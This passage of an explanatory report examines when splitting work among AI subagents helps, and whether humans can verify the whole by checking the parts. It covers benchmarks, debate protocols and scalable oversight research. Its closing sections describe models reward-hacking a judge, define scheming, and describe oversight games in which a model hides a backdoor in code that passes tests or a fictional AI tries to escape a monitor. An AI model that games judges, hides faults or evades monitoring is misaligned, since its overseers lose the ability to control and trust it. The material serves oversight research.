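Isolation also has drawbacks. The parent has to repeat facts it already has, and in Piriyakulkij and colleagues' tests, subagents used substantially more tokens overall. Subagents can also make choices that don't fit together. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argues against multi-agent systems mainly because of this problem. Yan imagines a parent agent that has to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for the bird. The first misunderstands and builds something like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original.

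Giving both subagents the original request would help, but they could still draw in different styles because neither can see the other's work. In the bridge report, one agent might assume that traffic will grow by 1% a year and another that it won't grow at all, and neither would think to mention it. Yan concluded that agents should share their full records, and that developers should by default rule out designs in which agents don't.

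### Where a task comes apart

Yuan and colleagues give a more precise account of when isolation does harm. They treat a run as a graph with an arrow from step *i* to a later step *t* if the agent would do noticeably worse at *t* without step *i* in its context:

$$Q_t(a_t \mid o_t, \mathcal{H}_t \setminus \{x_i\}) < Q_t(a_t \mid o_t, \mathcal{H}_t) - \delta$$

Here *Q* is the expected result of the action *aₜ*, given the new observation *oₜ* and the history *Hₜ*. On the left, the history lacks step *xᵢ*. The threshold *δ* excludes trivial differences.

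Suppose one agent checks the bridge's piers in seven steps. It reads the erosion survey (1), recalculates the depth of erosion (2) and compares the result with the report's claim (3). Then it reads the pier drawings (4), works out the load on the piers (5) and checks whether they can carry it (6). Finally, it writes a verdict (7).

```text
1 ──► 2 ──► 3 ══╗
└───────────┘   ║
                ╠══► 7
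4 ──► 5 ──► 6 ══╝
└───────────┘
```

The double lines are bridge edges, a graph theory term for arrows whose removal splits the graph into unconnected parts. Cutting both separates the erosion check, the load check and the verdict, so two subagents could do the checks and the parent could give the verdict. If every step adds one page to the context, a single agent carries a total of 21 pages of earlier text over the run. With the split, each subagent carries three pages and the parent carries two for the verdict, for a total of eight.

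Now suppose step 6 also needs the erosion depth from step 2, because erosion reduces the load a pier can carry. This extra arrow connects the two halves by a second route, so cutting any single arrow no longer separates them. The graph then has no bridge edges, and a single agent should do the whole check.

An agent can't draw this graph in advance, because it discovers what each step needs only as it works. Yuan and colleagues' method, SAIGE, predicts bridge edges during the run. After each step, it estimates which later steps will need the result. If only one will, and the link to that step looks like a bridge edge, the parent starts a subagent for the work beyond the link and waits. If the subagent fails, the parent records the failure and tries again. Subagents fetch other agents' results when they need them.

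The researchers compared SAIGE with a single agent and three other subagent methods, all in the same harness. These are the scores out of 100 with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Other subagent methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo Bench | Writing a whole software library | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
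| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday tasks with files | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

On the two coding benchmarks, the three other methods did worse than a single agent, while SAIGE roughly matched it, partly because it did not always divide the work. SAIGE's clear gains were on research and everyday tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the single agent scored highest on both coding benchmarks, and SAIGE's lead on AgentIF-OneDay fell from 18 points to 12.

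According to Yuan and colleagues, coding tasks have fewer bridge edges because later steps keep using files and results from much earlier ones. One Terminal-Bench task was to build the game Doom for a simulated processor. The processor's memory layout determined the right build settings, but the predicted graph omitted that link. One subagent kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while another kept rebuilding the game and waiting for a version that worked.

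On AgentIF-OneDay, SAIGE's predictions had an F1 score, which combines false and missed predictions, of only 0.66 out of 1. Predicting a bridge edge that didn't exist seemed to do more harm than missing a real one, so an agent in doubt should probably keep the work together. The explanation comes from finished runs. It fits the four benchmarks well, but a harder test would be to measure the graphs of new tasks first and then predict where subagents would improve the results.

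### Deeper trees and larger teams

In the main tests, Yuan and colleagues allowed at most four agents, including the parent, and one level of subagents. They then relaxed both limits for SAIGE. On AgentIF-OneDay, the scores were:

| Most agents allowed | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.3 | 67.9 | – |
| 4 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

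All these scores are above the single agent's 53.6, but larger and deeper teams mostly did worse than smaller, shallower ones. The team with six agents and three levels also took in twice as many tokens as the best-scoring team. The pattern was similar for research reports and for two of the other subagent methods.

This is probably because the tasks have few parts. Tasks on AgentIF-OneDay have 2.82 bridge edges on average. Cutting those edges gives just under four parts, which is about the number of agents in the best team, so adding a fifth agent means splitting work that belongs together.

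The experiment is weaker evidence about large trees. Four agents can reach three levels only in a chain where each agent starts one other, so we can't infer from a low score there how a tree of 17 agents would do on a twelve-chapter report. Depth can help when the task itself has many levels, as it did in Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, an extra level hurt the performance of Qwen3-Coder, whose subagents made coding errors too. So a deeper tree needs both a task with enough separate parts and a model that delegates reliably.

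Other studies find somewhat different limits on the number of agents. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with around eight agents, although total token use kept rising as the team grew. Token use does not measure the quality of the work.

### Five ways to organise the same models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much broader comparison at Google and MIT. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using a single agent and four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In the second, they debated each other. In the third, a parent agent directed subagents and combined their findings. The fourth also had a parent, but its subagents could message each other directly.

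The setup with a parent and subagents is the closest to the trees of agents discussed in this report. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so an 81% rise on Finance Agent means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent's score | Parent with subagents | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +81% |
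| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 0% | +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −1% | +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in a game | 56.8% | −50% | −39% |

The average change across all the benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, but the differences among them were very large. In financial analysis, one subagent could read the news about a merger while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and didn't cover any of them in depth.

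PlanCraft tasks often take only a few moves. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and crafted the wall. A parent agent divided the same task among three subagents. One looked up the recipe, one checked the inventory and one did the crafting. The first two added nothing, since the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory.

Gandhi and colleagues got the opposite result in their own crafting game, but their recipes were several levels deep and they had trained the model to delegate. Kim and colleagues used models without such training and gave every design the same prompts, so better instructions might have reduced some of the losses.

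The researchers propose a rule of thumb based on their data that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. The rule matched 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two software benchmarks. But on Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged well below 45%, and the parent with subagents still did much worse. The statistical term behind the rule was also no longer significant when the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, SAIGE gained 18 points over a single agent that had already scored 53.6, although those points come from a grading scheme and aren't strictly comparable with the 45% threshold. A single agent's score is therefore a poor substitute for looking at how the task divides.

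They also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for a parent with subagents. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not the share of tasks that failed, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

The two software benchmarks are the weakest part of the study because each design attempted only 20 tasks per model there, so a single result could be off by about 20 percentage points. But Yuan and colleagues found the same contrast between separable and tightly connected work with newer models and mostly different benchmarks, so that contrast is the best-supported result on the question.

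### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups. Faulty specifications, such as an unclear task or role, made up 42% of failures, agents working at cross purposes 37%, and poor checking of results 21%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports these shares, apparently from an earlier version of the Cemri dataset with just over 200 records. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the dataset as 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks.

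A single agent can also misunderstand its task or fail to check its answer, so only the 37% clearly depends on having several agents. The taxonomy includes no single-agent runs, so it can't show whether teams fail more often. But Cemri and colleagues concluded, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, that better models alone won't remove all these failures, because capable members of a badly structured organisation can still fail.

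Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how unclear instructions lead to wasted work. In the first version of the company's research tool, the parent agent could write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both covered supply chains in 2025. Other early runs started 50 subagents for a simple question.

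The developers responded by having the parent give each subagent longer and more exact instructions, with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. They also added rules about effort to the prompt. Finding a simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison should take two to four subagents, and complex research should take more than ten subagents.

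### One agent writes and the others help

In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) partly revised the position he took in his first essay ten months earlier. He still thinks agents work badly when they change the same software in parallel, because their unstated decisions conflict. But Cognition successfully uses a narrower arrangement in which one agent makes all the changes and others contribute information or advice.

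One example is code review. After Devin writes a change to a program, a second agent looks for bugs, and the two go back and forth until they have dealt with most of them. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, about 58% of them severe. Cognition found that this works best when the reviewer starts without any of the writer's context. The reviewer then has a short context and has to work out from the code what the program does, so it may question an assumption that the writer took from the user's instructions.

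A second arrangement lets a small, cheap model ask a larger one for advice. Here, unlike in the first arrangement, Cognition's developers settled on sharing the small model's full context, because the larger model might otherwise give advice without knowing something important. They also encourage the small model to ask broad questions, such as what to do next, because it may not know what it has missed. The first small model they tried still wasn't good enough at recognising when it needed help.

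Cognition has also started to let a manager agent divide larger projects among other copies of Devin. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and they wrote as if the other agents had information that was only in the manager's context. Subagents didn't pass on discoveries that were important to other subagents unless the developers had specifically arranged for this.

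All of this is Cognition's account of its own product. The company doesn't give bug counts for a reviewer that shares the writer's context, or compare the managers with a single agent on the same projects. But the account fits the problem of conflicting decisions well. A reviewer or adviser can't introduce a second drawing style, because only the writer decides what goes into the game.

### How much should a subagent know?

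The right amount of context depends on the subagent's role. A reviewer works well with almost none, an adviser is safer with everything, and a subagent that carries out part of a task needs something in between. For this last role, Piriyakulkij and colleagues show that the form of the handover matters as much as its length.

One study compared two ways of using skill packages, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. An agent can load a package into its own context, or it can start a subagent with the package and receive only the result. Loading packages into the main context worked as well as using subagents, or better, when the packages were ones people had written for a benchmark called SkillsBench. Few of those packages specified what information the job required or what it should return.

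The researchers then made new packages with an explicit contract for both. Subagents using these packages did better than a single agent that loaded them, and smaller models gained the most. For stronger models, such as GPT-5.3 Codex, subagents also reduced the peak context on more than 80% of tasks.

The conditions were favourable because a program wrote the new packages from successful runs on the same benchmark, and the results cover only the 64 of 87 tasks for which this worked. In real work, a parent agent often has to delegate tasks nobody has completed before. The comparison between the two uses of a package is still fair, because both had the same instructions.

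A contract for the erosion check might require the survey tables, the pier drawings and a statement of whether the deck can slide on its bearings. The parent would then have to supply that statement or notice that it lacked the information. In the earlier example, nothing showed that the fact about the rusted bearings was missing. The contract would make the omission visible, provided that its author knew bearings matter when the ground around a pier has eroded.

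When nobody can write such a list in advance, the subagent can ask for what it needs as it works. When Yuan and colleagues removed SAIGE's ability to fetch other agents' results, its score on AgentIF-OneDay fell from 71.8 to 66.2 and it used more tokens. On research reports, the score fell by less than two points, but the agents took in nearly 50% more tokens. Starting subagents with a small context and letting them request more therefore seems better than strictly limiting what they can see. This doesn't help in the rusted bearings example, though, because a subagent can only look for information it has some reason to think it needs.

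### Better division or more computation?

A team of agents usually does more computation than a single agent, which may explain part of the team's advantage. Anthropic reports that a parent agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The parent agent found the board members by splitting the search among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

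According to the same account, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as chats. The second figure is sometimes misquoted as a comparison with single agents. If these averages apply to the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent would. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. In Anthropic's results on BrowseComp, a set of web research questions, token use alone explained 80% of the variation.

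In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. They used questions that require several facts in a chain, such as who designed the bridge in the town where a certain composer was born. The single agents consistently matched or outperformed the teams.

They explain this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that subagents write from it, then

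$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C),$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A half-page summary of 25 pages can't contain more information about the bridge than those pages do. An agent that used its whole context perfectly would therefore lose something, or at best lose nothing, by reading summaries.

Real agents don't use their contexts perfectly, and subagents are meant to solve that problem. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent uses a long context poorly, or when the team gets more computation. The theorem is about the information present, so a developer can't use it to determine at what length a summary becomes more useful than the original.

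Kim and colleagues also tried to keep computation equal, but their account of it is hard to follow. They say every design had the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. Yet they also give teams token budgets of 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's, and their figures for success per token imply that a parent with subagents used about three times as many tokens as a single agent. If that is right, the losses in their table are more striking, because the teams did worse despite using more tokens.

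Yuan and colleagues' token counts help separate the two explanations. On research reports, SAIGE read slightly fewer tokens than the single agent but wrote 20 million instead of 7 million. A model reasons in the tokens it writes, so SAIGE did almost three times as much reasoning and gained less than four points. On everyday tasks, it wrote about 3 million tokens instead of 2 million and gained 18 points. The everyday-task result is much better evidence for division itself, although SAIGE could retry a failed part and the single agent was given no equivalent retries.

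The other good case for subagents comes from training. Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agents beat a single agent that had up to 25 attempts at each crafting task, so repeated tries alone couldn't explain their lead. With Kimi K2.5, however, a single agent got most of the gain that subagents gave on BrowseComp by discarding old context, so much of the subagents' benefit there came from avoiding a full context.

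Subagents are usually worth using for broad searches in which each item can be found independently, because they find more and finish sooner. Anthropic cut the time for complex research by up to 90% by running subagents and their tools in parallel. This speedup remains a benefit even if a single agent with the same number of tokens would eventually find as much. A single agent, perhaps with a second to review the result, is the better default for most software work and for chains of reasoning that fit comfortably into one context.

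The bridge report needs both kinds of work. Twelve subagents could collect every figure, defect and stated assumption from its chapters, because that is a broad search. Whether the piers will stand depends on facts from several chapters, so one agent should make that judgment, with all twelve lists in its context and the ability to open any page. The report is about 200,000 tokens long, which is around where Willison says models often begin to do worse. A single agent that reads all of it might still do nearly as well as this combination, and would be the obvious system to test first.

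## Can a person check the whole by checking the parts?

A single agent might do nearly as well as the tree, but the official can have the tree's work checked piece by piece. Suppose twelve engineers find no mistakes in the twelve half-page answers. She would like to conclude that the verdict is right too.

Even if all twelve answers are correct, they may not settle whether the bridge is safe. None of the engineers has checked whether they do, because each had only one answer and 25 pages.

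The division may have left something out. For example, barges may pass under this bridge, but the report has no chapter on collisions. No reader's instructions mention barges, so all twelve answers can be correct even though nobody has asked whether a pier would survive a collision.

The parts may also share a false assumption. If every chapter takes the thickness of the deck from the original drawings, but the builders made it thicker and therefore heavier, each calculation can still follow correctly from the drawings. The engineers would approve them all, and the agreement between chapters would look like confirmation. (Copies of one model can add shared mistakes of their own, as the voting experiments showed.)

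Each part may also be acceptable alone but not in combination with the others. Suppose the designers made the bridge strong enough to carry 125% of the load they expected. Rust has since taken away a tenth of that strength, which leaves 112.5%. Heavier lorries have raised the load to 110%, and a new road surface adds another 8%. Each chapter describes one of these changes and correctly notes that the safety margin covers it. With all three changes, the load is 118%, but the bridge can carry only 112.5%. Any two of them would still be safe, so even if a separate reader checked each pair of chapters, every reader would approve the bridge.

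Parts that look harmless individually can add up to a harmful whole, whether by accident or because someone arranged them that way.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Research on debate has closely examined whether a person can check the whole by checking the parts. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other in short statements before a human judge. In the recursive form, one debater supports its answer with several claims, and the other picks the claim it considers wrong. They repeat this on that claim until they reach a dispute the judge can settle directly. The judge follows only one path through the tree of claims and relies on the debaters' rivalry to lead her to any flaw.

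*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests in which people debated physics problems and other people judged the debates. The judges had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem alone.

Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters made only true claims that together gave a misleading impression, so the researchers added a question to every round about which answer the claims would support if they were all true. The opponent could attack that as well. The official could similarly ask a thirteenth engineer whether the twelve answers, if correct, settle the matter.

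Other debaters used vague words and decided later what they had meant. The remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment of the statement. The copy's context was limited purely for oversight, so that it couldn't adapt its answer to the rest of the debate.

A dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

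Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can show that it has smaller factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any can choose a number *X* of suitable size and claim that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater can say which, because they would have to learn where a factor lies, and nobody can do that in a reasonable time.

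Arguments about ordinary matters can have the same structure. Suppose the bridge will not last fifty years, and an agent has to defend the claim that it will. The agent picks a statement that has about an even chance of being true, such as "the river will remove less than two metres of its bed", and makes two claims:

1. The river will remove less than two metres of its bed.
2. If the river removes less than two metres, the bridge will last fifty years.

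Exactly one of the two claims is false. If the first is true, the second is false, because the bridge won't last. If the first is false, the second is true, because in logic an "if" claim is false only when its condition holds and its conclusion doesn't. The agent knows no better than its opponent which claim is false, and it can divide each claim again by the same method. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, 127 of them true.

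Suppose an official checks randomly chosen steps of a 100-step argument, which fails if any step is wrong. Before she starts, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument contains a flaw. If it does, only one step is wrong, and each step is equally likely to be the one.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw if there is one | Her remaining suspicion if every step was sound |
|---|---|---|
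| 10 | 10% | 47% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 90 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |

If a person carefully checks ten steps and finds no errors, her suspicion that the conclusion is wrong falls from 50% to 47%. An honest opponent can't help much, because it can only say that the conclusion is wrong and that any given step has a 1% chance of being the reason.

A dishonest opponent can make the same claim about a sound argument. Either way, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who insists it contains a mistake. The steps she checks are always correct if the argument is honest and almost always correct if it is dishonest.

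She also has to be very reliable. If she wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred, she will reject 63% of sound arguments with 100 steps. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

A judge would probably struggle to recognise obfuscated arguments by their style, because many honest arguments are also long and made of parts that all depend on each other. An expert who explains a conclusion to a layperson has to replace her practised intuitions with many small steps. She might also sense that an argument takes an odd route and still be unable to justify her suspicion to the judge. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments, one of the researchers replied that they had not tested this systematically,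 so it isn't clear how general the problem is.

The bridge report is small enough to avoid this problem. Twelve engineers can check its twelve answers, and they could check 100 steps too. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there are enough people or models to check every step, no clever debate is needed, because the debaters can write out their whole arguments for a checker to go through. The problem arises with trees so large that people can look at only a tiny fraction of each one, which is the case factored cognition was meant for.

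This problem also affects iterated amplification. A reply in the discussion of the report describes the equivalent as a division that includes questions the model can't answer. Without unpacking the entire tree of questions, people can't always tell whether it divided the task well or included such questions and got the wrong result.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which a debater can win against a flawed argument without finding the flaw. One agent, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong, states whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that claim into smaller ones.

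The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimator was, and the prover gains only if it correctly said whether the estimate was too high or too low. In the last round, the error is measured against a human judgement. In earlier rounds, it is measured by comparing the estimate for a claim with the estimates for its parts.

With 100 steps, the estimator can reply that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false. It can then give each step a 99% chance of being true and still call the conclusion certainly false, without contradiction. Whichever step the prover picks, the estimate is only about one percentage point off, so the prover gets almost no reward.

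But a dishonest estimator can give the same reply to an honest prover whose 100 steps are all sound. Each estimate is again off by one percentage point, and the prover gets almost no reward for being right. The rules can't distinguish the two cases, so both arguments are rejected.

Honest provers therefore need arguments that don't depend so delicately on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. Let *M*(*z*) be the conclusion that follows from the correct answers *z* to the parts, and let *z*′ be a set of answers in which each one has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*,

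$$\Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A small *ρ* means small doubts about the parts create only a small doubt about the whole. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps to hold, a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 100% doubt about the conclusion, so *ρ* is 100.

An argument that rests on a majority is easier to check by sampling. Suppose the ground around a pier counts as firm if most of 99 soil samples are firm, and an agent claims that 66 of them are. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 samples are firm, so at least 17 of the agent's 66 claims are false. One random check among the 66 then has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim, so *ρ* is about 4. Ten such checks would find a false claim 95% of the time, whereas ten checks on the chain of 100 steps would find its flaw only 10% of the time.

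With stability defined, the main theorem has two halves. If an honest prover can answer every subquestion and has a *ρ*-stable argument with *d* levels, its expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where the estimator can make *η* smaller by using more computation. A prover that wants the full reward has to answer nearly all questions correctly. Developers could also tell from the average reward whether training had worked.

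The second half doesn't need stability, because a false argument fails whether or not it is stable. The method does reject some correct answers when the arguments for them are unstable. For a bridge, that is better than accepting a wrong answer, but if the method rejects every complicated report, the official using it will soon look for another.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong verdict on this bridge. The known bound on the estimator's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra part in a division, so a single division into 100 parts is infeasible. The prover could arrange the 100 steps as a tree with two parts at each point, but this wouldn't make the argument more stable, because each division has a *ρ* of 2 and these multiply to 128 over seven levels.

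The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the proof was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

### How many checks are enough?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that connects stability and checking more directly. The first debater divides its claim into parts and states an answer to each. The second calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second picks a part at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter more, and the debate continues on that part until a human judges the last claim.

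The second debater needs to understand only how the parts combine, not which of them are false. If the original answer is wrong, one run of this protocol exposes it with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one in the earlier work was an average. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, no matter what the other does.

Suppose the bridge has four piers, which must all be sound, and the evidence for each is a set of 99 soil samples as before. If the bridge is wrongly judged sound, a pier picked at random will be unsound at least a quarter of the time, and checking a random sample from an unsound pier will expose a false claim about a quarter of the time. One check therefore catches the error with a probability of about 1/16, and 47 checks catch it with a probability of 95%. That is far fewer checks than examining all 396 samples, and the difference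 grows with the size of the tree.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from verdicts on individual claims. For an argument with 100 steps that must all hold, a checker needs at least 90 verdicts to be right 95% of the time, even with an honest AI helper. This suggests that the obfuscated arguments problem reflects a limit on what spot checks can establish more than a weakness of particular debate rules.

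The official can also use this to decide what to ask for. She should have someone check a link every time if the argument can't hold without it, but checking a sample is enough where many independent pieces of evidence support the link. If a report rests on one long calculation alone, its author could add a load test or a second survey so that the conclusion depends less on any single page. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar split, in which software checks mathematical proofs completely and debate handles less exact evidence.

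None of this helps if the work is divided badly, because the theorems assume that correct answers to the parts give the correct answer to the whole. They also assume that a person can judge the last claim correctly, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some parts of a difficult research question will remain hard to judge even for experts. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant a given experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims. If their uncertainty about one part is correlated with their uncertainty about others, their judgements are difficult to combine into an overall assessment.

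Researchers have also begun to test whether models can learn such a game. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text, with a larger model giving the final judgements. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's claims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50%.

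Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Their models were weak, their trees were shallow, and they didn't test arguments with hidden flaws. The result shows that rules that reward honesty in theory may give a model too little to learn from in practice. It provides almost no evidence about how current frontier models would perform.

### Does the verdict depend on the answers?

When the official checks the half page about erosion, she learns something about the verdict only if the verdict depended on that half page. The first agent might have decided from the contents page that the bridge is safe, then collected twelve answers and ignored them. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

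Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether division helps with this. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether two bands had the same number of members, to a model related to Claude 1.3 and compared three ways of reasoning. In the first, the model reasoned step by step in one context. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them, also in one context. In the third, it wrote subquestions, answered each in a separate context that didn't include the original question, and then used the answers to reach a conclusion.

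| | Step by step | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed when the reasoning contained an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt favoured a particular answer | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

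When researchers put a mistake into the model's step-by-step reasoning, it still gave the same final answer more than 90% of the time. A person checking that reasoning would often have been checking something that didn't affect the answer. Splitting the question into subquestions made the final answer depend much more on the stated steps, and most of that improvement didn't require separate contexts.

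Separate contexts mattered more for bias. If a user mentions which answer she expects, her remark may shift a model's answer towards it without appearing in the model's explanation. A subagent that never receives the remark can't be influenced by it. In the bridge example, if the official wrote that she hoped to reopen the road by Friday, the first agent would see that but the subagent reading the erosion survey wouldn't. Writing subquestions in one context didn't protect against this, and it led to more bias than ordinary reasoning did.

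Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The same model answered 79.7% of questions correctly when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the benefit from reasoning. Even in the best case, adding a mistake to the reasoning left two thirds of the final answers unchanged. Some of the mistakes may not have mattered to the conclusion, but the stated parts were clearly not a full account of how the model decided.

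These results come from one older model and fairly short questions. Newer models trained to reason at length may respond differently to all three treatments. The official can still run the same kind of test on her own tree. If she changes the erosion answer from favourable to unfavourable and has the first agent write its verdict again, the verdict should change.

### What weaker judges can do

Experiments from 2026 give some idea of how well a weak judge can supervise a stronger model. Most of them used debates, with another model as the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. On problems in code, logic and mathematics, debate improved the judge's decisions only if the judge was capable enough. For example, Gemini 3 Flash was capable enough when the debater was the stronger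 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A judge's scores also have to stay reliable when a model is trained to maximize them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, describes a failure of this kind on mathematics problems with known answers. When the researchers trained a single model on a judge's scores, the scores kept rising while the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate reduced the problem. *debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that more rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit in settings where a model had learned to exploit it.

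These results are encouraging for oversight by argument. But a judge who picks the better of two answers has an easier task than an official who must approve finished work from its parts, with no rival agent to point out what is missing. Ought's film-review experiment was closer to the official's task, and its judges often failed to notice missing evidence.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the evidence on whether people benefit from AI help as mixed. It cites CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques. CriticGPT improved individual people's judgements, but people and the model together did no better than the model alone. The paper also lists which tasks divide usefully as an open question.

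People can divide the checking by field of expertise when no single expert can judge a whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which mark a particular answer as wrong without giving the right one. If a crack has ten possible causes, a corrosion expert may be able to rule out corrosion without knowing the true cause.

Many such partial judgements can show how accurate a system is. Suppose each expert rules out one of the nine wrong causes at random. When the system is wrong, its answer will match the excluded cause a ninth of the time. If 2% of all its answers match, about 18% are wrong, and its accuracy is about 82%. The official would know how far to trust the system in general, but not whether it was right about this crack.

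### Overseers stacked in levels

Even when the work is divided well, a person may not be able to judge what the most capable models produce. One proposal is to have a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Like the inductive argument for iterated amplification, this works only if every step works.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how likely it is to succeed. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a stronger Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each model gets an Elo rating, the measure chess players use, for each role. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

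$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, and one game in eleven when Houdini is 400 points ahead. The researchers measured general ability with a separate rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, then looked at how skill in each game rises with general ability.

They used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to find out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and another inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

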